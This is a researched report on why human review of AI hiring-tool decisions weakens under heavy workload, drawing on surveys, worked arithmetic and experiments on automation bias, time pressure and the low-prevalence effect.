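# Human review of automated hiring decisions: why it fails under workload, and who is blamed

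## Where does a person enter an automated hiring process?

In human review of automated hiring decisions, a person checks the output of recruiting software and must act on it before it takes effect. This report calls the software a screening tool and the person, usually a recruiter or hiring manager, the reviewer. A screening tool may score a CV, rank applications, or recommend that the employer reject someone. Researchers and policymakers often recommend this arrangement, which they call "human in the loop". *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the prevailing guidance for hiring tools, under which people keep the power to review or alter the software's decisions before anyone carries them out.

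How much a person decides in an automated hiring process depends on the stage at which they enter it. Li, Lassiter and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Hiring in Practice*, treat hiring as a series of decision points, and most applicants leave at the early ones. An employer can therefore truthfully say that a person chose the new hire, even if software alone rejected nearly everyone else.

### One vacancy, from application to rejection notice

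Software can influence a hiring decision before anyone applies. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiters in late 2025 about generative AI, which helped define job qualifications and wrote rubrics for marking interview answers. The recruiters generally believed that they had final authority, but Surati and colleagues conclude that the software had already shaped the material they based their decisions on. The researchers selected people who already used generative AI, and only 19 of the 560 they approached on LinkedIn took part, so the interviews can show how this influence works but not how common it is.

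After the job is advertised, applicants answer knockout questions, such as whether they have the right to work in the country or can work weekends. A wrong answer ends the application under a rule that someone at the company wrote in advance. Li and colleagues found chatbots doing this screening as the first point of contact, though an ordinary web form can do it too.

Next, a scoring tool compares each CV with the criteria for the job and returns a number or a label such as "weak match". A setting determines how that score is used. TechTarget's *AI hiring needs a decision trail* distinguishes between a score that serves as one input among several, a score that ranks people, and a score that works as a cutoff. A cutoff rejects everyone who scores below it. A ranking formally rejects nobody, but a recruiter who reads the top 50 of 240 applications and then fills the job has turned down the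 other 190 applicants without opening their applications.

Applicants who get through may face a test or a recorded interview. Li and colleagues describe written or multiple-choice tasks, games that infer traits from how a person plays, and one-way video interviews in which applicants record answers to set questions. Li and colleagues conducted their own interviews in 2020, and the products have since changed. Amazon Connect Talent, one of TechTarget's examples, conducts the interview itself, analyses the answers and gives recruiters a transcript and a dashboard. Greenhouse, a company that sells hiring software, surveyed 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries and found that 41% already used AI interviews, according to The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026).

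By this stage, a hiring manager may be reading a software-written summary of the applicant. Similar software can draft the rejection letter, and sometimes the feedback that explains it, so the reviewer has text to check rather than a score. Sending can also be automatic. *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* (Bramwell, 2026) reports on a poll of 1,000 US hiring managers by the careers site Resume Genius, in which 13% said that AI could send messages or move candidates forward by itself when they met preset criteria.

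### Where the reviewer can stand

In one arrangement, a person must review the tool's output for each applicant before that applicant advances or gets a rejection notice. This is probably what most people imagine when an employer says that a person makes the final decision. It also takes the most staff time, because each new application adds to the reviewer's queue.

Giving the reviewer only the shortlist takes less of the reviewer's time. In *474 applications per role*, a pitch for its own screening software, Metaview promises to narrow hundreds of applications to a reasoned shortlist, with a human making every call "from there". Recruiters could presumably still open the applications further down, but the selling point is that they no longer have to do the first read. Recruiters who use the tool this way will not see most of the people it marked as weak.

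A screening tool can mistakenly advance an unsuitable applicant or reject a suitable one. A reviewer who sees only the shortlist can correct only the first kind of mistake. If 242 people apply and the tool shortlists 20, there may be five good applicants among the 222 it rejects. More time, training or scepticism would not help the reviewer recover any of those five, because their applications are not on the shortlist.

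The reviewer also gets no signal that something went wrong, since a strong shortlist looks the same whether the tool dropped five good people or fifty. Recruiters seem to be aware of this problem. In a 2026 Greenhouse report covering 665 US recruiters and hiring managers, only 21% of recruiters were "very confident" that their systems were not rejecting qualified candidates, according to IT Brew's *How to ensure AI tools aren't filtering out good IT candidates*. Most people leave the process in its early stages, as Greenhouse's chief executive, Daniel Chait, told The Irish Times that only five in 100 applications reach an interview.

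Some employers bring a person in only on appeal. The tool's output takes effect, and a reviewer looks at it if the applicant objects. This reaches rejected applicants only if they know there is something to contest. The Irish Times reports that 39% of Irish jobseekers who had done an AI interview never heard back from the employer, which makes it hard for them to appeal.

Finally, a reviewer can track how many people the tool advances overall, which groups they come from, and how its choices compare with those people would have made. According to IT Brew, the consultancy West Monroe ran a candidate-finding tool alongside its staff's manual selection for six months before adopting it. Staff found that the tool left out people whom human reviewers preferred, and worked with the vendor to adjust it. They now run similar tests twice a year. Such checks can improve a tool for the next vacancy,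 but they do little for an applicant whom a live tool has already rejected unless somebody reopens the file.

Employers can combine these positions. At the cybersecurity company Huntress, recruiters check both the tool's top matches and its low ones, so a person reviews at least some of the applicants the tool rated poorly.

### Two meanings of "reject"

In hiring review, "approve" and "reject" can refer to either the software's output or the applicant, so a reviewer who "approves" a recommendation may be rejecting a person. Li and colleagues write of a hiring team that decides whether to advance or reject an applicant, while *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (2022) describes a human who accepts or rejects recommendations.

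In the rest of this report, "accept" means that a reviewer leaves the system's output unchanged, and "override" means that the reviewer changes it. "Advance" and "turn down" refer to the employer's decision about an applicant. Accepting a recommendation to turn someone down therefore turns that person down, and overriding it advances them.

Rubber-stamping means accepting a tool's outputs without an examination that could have changed the result. A high acceptance rate does not prove it. If a tool is right 96 times in 100, a flawless reviewer accepts 96 outputs and overrides four. A reviewer who overrides four at random has the same totals but has probably caught none of the errors. The override rate, which is the share of all outputs that the reviewer changes, is 4% for both. They differ in their catch rate, which is the share of the tool's wrong outputs that the reviewer changes. It is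 100% for the first reviewer and averages 4% for the second.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output against, or instead of, other available evidence. Wilson and colleagues use the related term over-reliance for people who follow incorrect advice from AI. Automation bias often occurs alongside a failure to examine the application, but either can occur alone. A reviewer with automation bias may read the whole CV, notice that the applicant fits, and still defer to a low score. Another reviewer may distrust the tool entirely but click "accept" all afternoon because there is no time to do anything else, and telling that reviewer to be more sceptical would not help.

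### How common is human review?

A widely repeated figure suggests that human review before every rejection is the norm. The University of Washington's announcement of the experiment by Wilson and colleagues quoted lead author Kyra Wilson as saying that, in one survey, 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review. The announcement does not name the survey, but it is almost certainly a 2024 survey by Resume Builder, a site for people writing CVs. The paper cites that survey when it states that only 21% of companies reject applicants without human review, which leaves roughly 80% that do not.

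Resume Builder's *7 in 10 Companies Will Use AI in Hiring in 2025* does not support the subtraction. In 21% of companies, AI rejected candidates at all stages without human review. In another 50%, it did so only at the initial CV screen. The remaining 29% kept human oversight of every rejection. The 80% figure therefore counts as "reviewed" the half of companies that let software reject people alone at the stage with the most candidates. SHRM, the US association for human-resources professionals, cites the same survey as showing that 71% of organisations let AI reject candidates without human oversight. SHRM's reading fits these numbers, and the better figure for review before every rejection is 29%.

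Even that deserves some caution. Resume Builder used a polling platform to survey 948 business leaders online in October 2024, and they answered for their whole company. Other surveys found very different results. In *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, by MyPerfectResume, another CV-writing site, 65% of employers said AI automatically rejects candidates before any human review. In the Resume Genius poll that Bramwell reports, only 6% said AI could advance or reject people with limited human review, while 32% said AI recommends or ranks candidates and humans make all final hiring decisions.

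Much of the disagreement may come from the wording. Another 19% in the Resume Genius poll said that AI screens out some candidates using rules set by humans. A manager whose system drops everyone who fails a knockout question could truthfully choose that answer in one survey and "AI rejects before human review" in another. "Humans make all final hiring decisions" can also be true when a tool has already removed most applicants.

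A regulator's inquiry is stronger evidence than any of these polls. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law in the UK, committed itself to scrutinising major employers and recruitment platforms, and published its findings in *Recruitment rewired*. According to SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment*, the ICO's key finding is that many employers who automate recruitment are likely to be relying on solely automated decisions, meaning decisions without what the law counts as meaningful human involvement. The word "likely" is the ICO's own, and the finding doesn't include a percentage, but it is consistent with the 29%. Some employers may be changing their approach. In the Greenhouse survey of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers, 49% suggested that they were adding human input earlier in the process to monitor the AI's decisions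 better.

### How many applications arrive

Employers usually say they use screening tools because they get so many applications, and most of the figures on application volume come from companies that sell the tools. The best-known figure, from Greenhouse, is about 242 applications per opening in 2025, nearly triple the number in 2017. IT Brew gives this as the average for the year, but the original Business Insider article, as quoted in the blog post *Congestion and signaling in the job market* (2025), gives it as the average for a single quarter. Metaview, citing Greenhouse's 2026 benchmark of more than 17 million applications, puts the 2025 figure at 183 per role, up from about 98 in 2022. *For every 10 jobs, there are 2,539 applicants* (Royle, 2026) puts Greenhouse's count at about 254 applicants per job by August 2026.

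HR Dive reports that another vendor, Employ, counted 257.6 applications per job in 2025, up from 207.2 the year before. But iCIMS (2026), which also sells recruiting software, found an average of 31 applicants per open role. The vendors draw on different sets of employers, and none of these is a random sample of the labour market. The increases within Greenhouse's and Employ's data are easier to believe than any single vendor's average.

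Review is hardest for vacancies that receive far more applications than average. Erin Bortz, who manages corporate recruiting at Huntress, told IT Brew that she receives between 600 and more than 2,000 applications per role. Metaview estimates that a person takes 30 to 45 seconds to read an application quickly. At that pace, 242 applications take two to three hours, which one person can manage, but 2,000 take 17 to 25 hours.

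Suppose a screening tool recommends rejecting 1,800 applicants for a popular job, but 72 of them (4%) meet the employer's criteria and should advance. One reviewer has 10 hours to accept or override each recommendation before the rejection notices go out.

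## What does a heavy workload do to a reviewer's attention?

A reviewer with ten hours to check 1,800 recommendations has 20 seconds for each. In that time, the reviewer has to open the application, read it, compare it with the job criteria and click a button. Metaview estimated that a quick read alone takes 30 to 45 seconds.

The reviewer could instead read some applications properly and accept the tool's recommendation on the rest. At three minutes each, 10 hours covers 200 applications. If those 200 are a random sample, they include on average 8 of the 72 that the tool wrongly recommended rejecting. The other 64 are rejected no matter how good the reviewer is, because nobody reads them.

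### The time available for each file

A reviewer with T minutes to review N files has T/N minutes per file. If one proper reading takes r minutes, the reviewer can read T/r files, which is T/(N × r) of the queue. If the reviewer picks files at random, that share is also the highest catch rate they can average. In the worked case it is 600/(1,800 × 3), or about 11%.

The table changes one number at a time and leaves the others as they are in the worked case.

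| Change | Time available per file | Files read properly | Wrong turn-downs among them, on average | Highest average catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 seconds | 200 | 8 of 72 | 11% |
| 20 hours instead of 10 | 40 seconds | 400 | 16 of 72 | 22% |
| 900 files instead of 1,800 | 40 seconds | 200 | 8 of 36 | 22% |
| 2% of recommendations wrong instead of 4% | 20 seconds | 200 | 4 of 36 | 11% |
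| One minute per reading instead of three | 20 seconds | 600 | 24 of 72 | 33% |

Doubling the hours or halving the queue doubles the possible catch rate. A more accurate tool wrongly rejects fewer people, but the reviewer still finds at most 11% of those mistakes. Faster reading looks like the best option in the table only because the calculation assumes that one minute with a CV is as good as three, which is doubtful. All of these figures are upper limits because they assume the reviewer spots every wrongful rejection they read. But a reviewer who knows where the tool tends to go wrong could read those files first and catch more mistakes than by reading a random sample.

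Spending three minutes on each of the 1,800 files would take 90 hours, or nine reviewers working 10 hours each. Employers have reasons not to assign that many reviewers, since they use screening tools largely to save recruiters' time. *Better Together* (2025), which evaluates AI interviews as a first screen, estimates that they cut recruiters' screening work from about 160 hours to 82. The estimate assumes that recruiters examine 200 applications at a time and stop once they have filled 35 slots for interviews with hiring managers, so they may not read every application even without AI interviews. Employers can also lose applicants if review takes too long. Bortz, the Huntress recruiter, told IT Brew that good candidates who wait two weeks for a reply may have already accepted another offer.

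*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) makes the general argument that when anyone can easily submit more material and review capacity grows slowly, review becomes nominal once the volume persistently exceeds that capacity. A team can clear the backlog from one busy week, but it never catches up if every week is busy. The claim rests on argument rather than experiment, though online job applications seem to fit its conditions well.

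### Too little time to read

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) put 12 people with grading experience in a similar position. The participants had 20 minutes to check a language model's marks on 82 student answers, or just under 15 seconds per answer. Most of them started by grading every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the model's. All four workshop groups later said this was unachievable.

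The graders then proposed checking only some of the answers, such as those with zero or full marks, or those where the model had given a student too few points to pass. Some also talked about picking the answers that were easiest or most fun to check. Choosing the easiest would be a bad way to sample job applications, because the tool's mistakes may not be in the short, conventional CVs. The workshops examined how people approached the checking, so there is no catch rate to compare with the 11% above.

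Other experiments test whether people rely more on software when they have to hurry. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues asked paid online participants to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to each alien's symptoms. Software recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%.

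In the second of their two experiments, which had 316 participants, some people had a timer that suggested 60 seconds per alien and others had none. When the recommendation appeared with the puzzle, people without a timer followed 41% of the wrong or second-best recommendations on average, while people with a timer followed 59%. The people with a timer also took 41 seconds per puzzle, compared with 76 for those without.

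Their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 0.74 with the timer and 0.77 without it. This is probably because people who rely on software also accept its good recommendations, which were the majority. An employer who looked only at the share of correct final decisions could therefore miss a large fall in the catch rate.

In the first experiment, with 159 participants, the increase from 51% without a timer to 56% with one was not significant. Participants alternated between five-minute shifts with and without the timer, and once they had worked with it, they stayed fast without it. Swaroop and colleagues don't know why. If recruiters do the same, they may not return to careful reading in a quiet week.

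Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, had 129 people judge whether two photographs, shown for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, were of the same person. Participants gave an answer, saw the verdict of simulated face-recognition software that was right 92.3% of the time, and then gave a final answer. They changed their answer on 17.7% of pairs shown for 2 seconds and 14.8% of pairs shown for 10 seconds, partly because their hurried first answers were worse and left more errors for the software to correct.

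When the software was wrong, people's accuracy fell after they saw its verdict, by 44% after a 2-second look and 31% after a 10-second look. The difference between the two speeds was not statistically significant, and the software made only two mistakes at each speed, too few to settle whether hurried people accept more errors. Confidence had a clearer effect. Participants who had called their first answer a guess switched to the software's wrong verdict 33% of the time, compared with 6.7% for those who had been definite. A reviewer who has had 20 seconds with a CV is presumably closer to guessing.

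Both of those experiments used members of the public. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 pathology staff, just over half of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The staff estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an estimate from software. A 10-second countdown ran for half of the images. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the software) to 1 (adopting its estimate), their reliance averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it.

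Staff abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice in 19 of 280 assessments, or about 7%, both with and without the countdown. But in those cases, their final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the software was right, so it does not mean that staff caught 93% of the software's errors.

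Many researchers consider it well established that people rely more on AI when they are hurried. *Offloading Score* (2026) uses this link to test a new measure of reliance, reasoning that a valid measure should give higher scores to people who have one hour for a programming task than to people who have four. But in an experiment described in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), people with more time to decide were more likely to abandon their first answer and accept the software's.

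The order of events may explain the difference. Swaroop and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people committed to an answer before seeing any advice. Having less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the advice less. People in a hurry seem to stick with whichever answer they already have. In the worked case, that answer is the tool's recommendation, which appears before the reviewer starts reading.

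In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who use AI agents said that under time pressure they put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI had produced its output. They were more careful when the stakes seemed high. Some accounts suggested that people had reduced their oversight without noticing at the time.

None of these experiments used recruiters. Recruiters report pressure, and some told Surati et al. that they had noticed colleagues closing cases faster. But nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies how much time recruiters have or how long their queue is.

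### Declining attention over a long session

Vigilance, the ability to keep noticing occasional signals during a long stretch of work, tends to decline as the work goes on. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on every file can still miss more by the end of the day. In their summary of earlier research, Hua and colleagues list this decline among the human limitations that face-recognition software does not share.

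Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reviewer recognises half of the wrong rejections in the first 900 files and a quarter of those in the last 900. Each half of the queue contains about 36 wrong rejections, so the reviewer catches about 18 in the first half and 9 in the second. A qualified applicant's chance of having a wrong rejection caught would then depend partly on where their file was in the queue.

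Vigilance experiments are an imperfect guide to how large this decline would be. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that participants in these experiments watch for brief signals, while someone who screens medical images can look at each one until they choose to move on. A CV also stays on the screen, so a recruiter whose mind drifts can reread the paragraph if there is time, but at 20 seconds a file there usually isn't.

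### Mistakes that rarely appear

If 4% of the recommended rejections are wrong, the reviewer sees on average one wrong rejection for every 24 correct ones. Psychologists have found that people are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare, a pattern known as the low-prevalence effect.

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published the founding experiment in Nature in 2005. Untrained participants searched for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task, and the researchers varied how often a target was present. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. These are percentages of the targets present, so having fewer targets to find does not by itself explain the increase.

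Researchers have since found the effect in searches for letters, road hazards, and signs of disease in mammograms and images of skin. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets when no more than 10% of searches contain one. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that also found the effect in trained radiologists and US airport screeners, and describes it as stubborn.

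Later work complicates the explanation. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that in some circumstances the effect comes from a habit of movement. People who repeatedly press the "nothing here" key get faster at pressing it, and may do so before they have looked properly. A reviewer who has clicked "accept" two dozen times in a row could easily pick up the same habit.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses to drifting attention instead. They tested 60 people on searches in which a target appeared either 10% or 50% of the time. If they are right, the low-prevalence effect and the decline in vigilance are partly the same problem, since a reviewer with almost nothing to find has little reason to stay alert.

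Giving people more time may not solve this. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven changes to the search task, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only change that helped people find more of the rare targets was inserting bursts of searches with frequent targets and feedback, which also led people to report more targets that weren't there. If an employer doubled a reviewer's hours, the reviewer could read twice as many files but might still miss many of the mistakes in them.

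The effect also makes a more accurate screening tool harder to check. If the tool in the worked case were wrong 1% of the time instead of 4%, it would wrongly recommend rejecting 18 people instead of 72, but the reviewer would probably miss a larger share of the 18. Applicants would still be better off overall, because even a reviewer who caught none of the 18 would leave fewer people wrongly rejected than one who caught half of the 72. But the reviewer would protect applicants less, and an employer would have less reason to cite human review as a safeguard.

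The time-pressure experiments don't capture this problem well, because the software in them made mistakes more often. In the alien experiment, it gave a wrong or second-best recommendation 40% of the time, so participants had regular reminders to doubt it. A reviewer whose tool is right 96% of the time gets far fewer reminders.

### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

A case from US health insurance shows how far review times can fall. In many states, a company doctor must review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, used a system called PXDX for some of these reviews. The system compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it, and flagged mismatches. Cigna's doctors then signed off on the denials in batches.

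Internal documents showed that the doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took about 10 seconds to submit 50. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months, which is about 40 hours of work at the average speed. At three minutes per claim, it would have taken 6,050 hours, or roughly three years of full-time work.

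Former employees said that these doctors did not see any patient records, so better concentration would not have helped them. The case is evidence of what can happen to a review requirement when a company sets the number of cases without regard to reading time, but it is poor evidence of how attention fades in a long queue. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how quickly they had cleared PXDX cases. A former executive who helped build the system told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection manually would have meant hiring many more medical directors.

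Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that PXDX let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. ProPublica's figures do not include the share of denials that were wrong, but an independent doctor judged that a $350 blood test Cigna had refused to cover was medically necessary.

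Two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued the company in federal court in California in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, their complaint alleges that Cigna broke state insurance rules by failing to carry out a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of members' claims. Cigna says it uses the technology to verify coding.

### How much of this applies to recruiters?

The evidence on hiring itself consists of application counts and the arithmetic based on them. This is enough to show that a recruiter who had 20 seconds per file did not read every file for three minutes. Any estimate of how many mistakes the recruiter would miss in that time is an inference from research on aliens, faces, tissue samples and luggage.

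That inference could be wrong in either direction. In the pathology experiment, more experienced staff relied less on the software, so recruiters who have read thousands of CVs may do better than online volunteers. Checking a CV also differs from checking an X-ray of a suitcase. One line, such as a required licence, may be enough to show that the tool was wrong about an applicant. But sometimes the reviewer has to weigh a whole career against the job criteria, and the tool's mistake is then probably easier to miss than a weapon in a bag. Recruiters also work for longer than the people in these experiments. Participants in the face-matching experiment took about 22 minutes on average, while the reviewer in the worked case has a 10-hour queue.

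The experiments also differed from recruiting because they limited the time for each case, whereas a recruiter has a pile of applications to get through. Rosbach and colleagues make a similar point about their own study, since time pressure in clinics usually comes from the number of cases rather than a fixed limit on each one. A recruiter can spend five minutes on one applicant and no time on the next 14. Because the experiments set a pace for each case, they provide little evidence about how people divide their time between cases, which may matter more in a long queue than how fast they read.

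## Do recruiters notice when the tool is wrong?

Several studies have examined how people respond to a screening tool's advice about job candidates, which is closer to a recruiter's work than judging faces or luggage. Some used professional recruiters, but none tested the effect of a long queue. The results were mixed. In one experiment people copied a biased tool almost exactly, and in another HR professionals ignored a tool so often that they earned less than they could have.

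### Copying a tool's racial preferences

Wilson and colleagues recruited 528 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They were not professional recruiters, although 39% reported a little experience in hiring or managing people. In each round, participants read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. The experiment covered 16 occupations, half of them well paid, such as sales engineer and nurse practitioner, and half poorly paid, such as housekeeper and usher.

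Four of the five candidates were men whose work histories a separate group of participants had rated about equally good. Two were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. Their names and club memberships signalled their race. The fifth candidate had a CV for a different occupation, and the tool never recommended that person. Participants still picked the fifth candidate in 15% of rounds, and the researchers discarded those rounds.

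Everyone completed the first round without a tool. In the other three rounds, simulated software recommended some of the candidates. Its advice was neutral in one of these rounds, moderately biased in another and severely biased in the remaining one. When severely biased, it recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other. The moderate bias either matched or reversed the preferences the researchers had measured in real language models.

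Participants chose three of the four qualified candidates, so they had to take two from one racial group and one from the other. Wilson and colleagues measured how often two of the three were White. These are their estimates for the well-paid jobs.

| Tool's advice | How often the tool favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
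| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

The widely quoted finding that people follow a biased tool "up to 90% of the time" comes from the last two rows. For the poorly paid jobs, participants sided with a severely biased tool in about 85% of rounds.

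All four candidates were qualified, so no single recommendation was wrong, and this result does not mean that participants missed 90% of the tool's errors. A participant who could not separate four equally good CVs lost nothing by taking the tool's two picks and adding one more person, and doing so would have produced the severe result. The mistake was in the pattern across many decisions, and each participant saw only one severely biased round. A recruiter who opens applications one at a time would have similar trouble spotting such a pattern.

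Distrusting the tool did not reliably stop people from being influenced by it. When it severely favoured non-White candidates for well-paid jobs, participants who rated its advice as poor were still 44.6% less likely to prefer White candidates than they were without a tool. Participants who called the advice unimportant changed their choices by only 4% on average when the bias matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49.3% when it went against them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people may notice a familiar kind of bias more easily. This part of the analysis was exploratory, so its findings are better treated as hypotheses than as firm results. Hiring experience didn't help to predict people's choices, but a sample of online participants is poorly suited to measuring the effect of a career in recruitment.

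The researchers also gave every participant an implicit association test, which measures how quickly a person sorts words and pictures into paired categories. This one paired race with social status. Some participants took it before choosing candidates and the rest afterwards. According to the paper's summary, taking it first could increase by 13% the selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype.

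The evidence for that figure is weak. Among people who took the test first, preference for Black and Hispanic candidates for well-paid jobs was 13.0% and 12.7% higher, respectively, and preference for Asian candidates for poorly paid jobs was 12.6% lower. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect that depended on the status of the job, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. Wilson and colleagues also found no significant evidence that the effect depended on what the tool recommended. The test may have made people's choices a little less stereotypical in general, rather than helping them resist the tool.

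Every participant had four minutes, or about one minute for each qualified CV. That is three times as long as the reviewer in the worked case has, so these participants copied the tool's choices under less time pressure than a recruiter with 1,800 files faces.

### Why a better tool may get less scrutiny

A recruiter who has seen a tool give good advice has less reason to check its next recommendation. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua models this idea mathematically and tests it on recruiters.

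In the model, an applicant is either suitable (q = 1) or unsuitable (q = 0), and p is the share of applicants who are suitable. The tool gives each applicant a score s between 0 and 1. A number a describes the tool's precision. When a = 1, the score contains no information, and as a grows, suitable applicants score closer to 1 and unsuitable ones closer to 0. The probability density of the score is a·s^(a−1) for a suitable applicant and a·(1−s)^(a−1) for an unsuitable one. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an applicant with score s is suitable:

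P(q = 1 | s) = p·s^(a−1) / [p·s^(a−1) + (1−p)·(1−s)^(a−1)]

The recruiter gains 1 from a correct decision and nothing from a wrong one. Examining the application costs C, which is between 0 and 1/2, and always reveals the right answer, so it is worth 1 − C. Following the tool costs nothing and is worth the probability that the tool is right. The recruiter therefore examines the application only when

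C ≤ P(q = 1 | s) ≤ 1 − C

The recruiter checks the doubtful cases and follows the tool when its score seems nearly certain. A more precise tool produces more such scores, so the recruiter checks fewer applications and nobody catches the few of these scores that are wrong.

The table works through the model with invented numbers, in which half of the applicants are suitable and C is 0.1.

| Precision (a) | Tool's accuracy on its own | Applications the recruiter examines | Final decisions that are wrong |
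|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 41% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.3% | 0.03% |

Improving the tool from 75% to 87.5% accuracy makes the final decisions slightly worse, because the recruiter examines about half as many applications. Improving it much further makes the decisions better again, even though the recruiter then hardly examines any applications. Dell'Acqua calls this a U-shaped relationship between the tool's precision and the accuracy of the final decision.

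The recruiter in this model is making a sensible choice. With the better tool, they skip 39 more examinations and make 0.6 more mistakes per 100 applications. The recruiter saves effort, while the mistakes mostly harm the employer and the applicants.

The model's least realistic assumption is that a recruiter who makes an effort is always right. Dell'Acqua makes this assumption to keep the mathematics simple, and argues that the same tension would remain if effort only improved the decision. Without that assumption, a recruiter who examines an application can also overrule a correct recommendation.

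In the worked case, an applicant whom the tool recommends rejecting has a 4% chance of being suitable. If nothing distinguishes one recommendation from another, the recruiter in the model opens a file only when the time and effort required are worth less than 4% of the value of a correct decision. A long queue presumably makes that time more valuable, since the recruiter could spend it on other files.

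### How recruiters used good and bad advice

To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters with at least a year's experience. He paid each recruiter their usual rate for one hour, about $40 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy. They reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and chose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an OECD survey of adult skills that had measured each person's mathematical ability, so Dell'Acqua could mark every decision as right or wrong.

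Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work with no tool or with one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. The instructions described the tool's accuracy. Recruiters got feedback on their first 12 decisions, which were practice, but not on the remaining 32. He excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

The figures in the table come from his average for recruiters without a tool and the differences he estimated for the other groups. The confidence-weighted score runs from 1 to 10 and is highest for a recruiter who is extremely confident and always right.

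| Tool | How often recruiters followed it | Correct decisions | Confidence-weighted score | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 19 |
| Always right | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 19 |

The clearest result is that recruiters with the 75% tool spent about 10 seconds longer on each application than recruiters without a tool. The difference in time between the 75% and 85% groups is very unlikely to be chance. The 75% group did not click on significantly more parts of the application (p = 0.29), so they seem to have thought for longer about roughly the same information.

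The effect on accuracy is much weaker. The two groups differed by one percentage point in correct decisions, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Recruiters with the weaker tool had a higher confidence-weighted score, but the difference was on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.06 or 0.05, depending on the controls for recruiter characteristics). The experiment therefore gives good evidence that recruiters look less carefully when they believe a tool is better, but only tentative evidence that their decisions get worse as a result.

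The weaker tool mainly helped recruiters who said they had considerable HR experience, raising their share of correct decisions by 3.1 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points for the others. But the experienced recruiters gained less from the tool that was always right, because they were more inclined to rely on their own judgement. Experience seems to make recruiters more willing to disagree with a tool, which can help only when the tool is wrong.

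These recruiters had time to spare, since 44 applications at 20 seconds each take about 15 minutes and Dell'Acqua had paid for an hour. Their pace matches the 20 seconds per file in the worked case, but they chose it themselves. Twenty seconds may also have been enough, because each application contained only a few short sections.

Dell'Acqua does not report how often recruiters caught the tool's mistakes, but his averages allow a rough estimate for the tool that was right on 85 of every 100 applications. Recruiters were right on about 74 and disagreed with the tool on about 26. Each decision was yes or no, so either the tool or the recruiter was right in every disagreement. Given their overall accuracy, the tool was right in about 18 of the disagreements and the recruiters in about 8. Recruiters therefore corrected roughly half of the tool's 15 mistakes and added about 18 of their own.

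The same calculation for the 75% tool gives a catch rate of about 95%, which is implausibly high for people who were right 72% of the time without help. One of the published averages for that group may not mean exactly what it appears to, so the estimate for the 85% tool is also uncertain.

### The popular account of this experiment

Many people know this experiment from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*. In a passage that Collins (2024) quotes in *Human-AI collaboration*, Mollick writes that recruiters with high-quality AI became lazy and careless and made worse decisions than recruiters with low-quality AI "or no AI at all".

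The last part does not match the working paper. Collins calculates from the paper's results that recruiters decided correctly 72.3% of the time without a tool and 74.4% of the time with the 85% tool. The difference is not statistically significant, but it is in the opposite direction from the book's.

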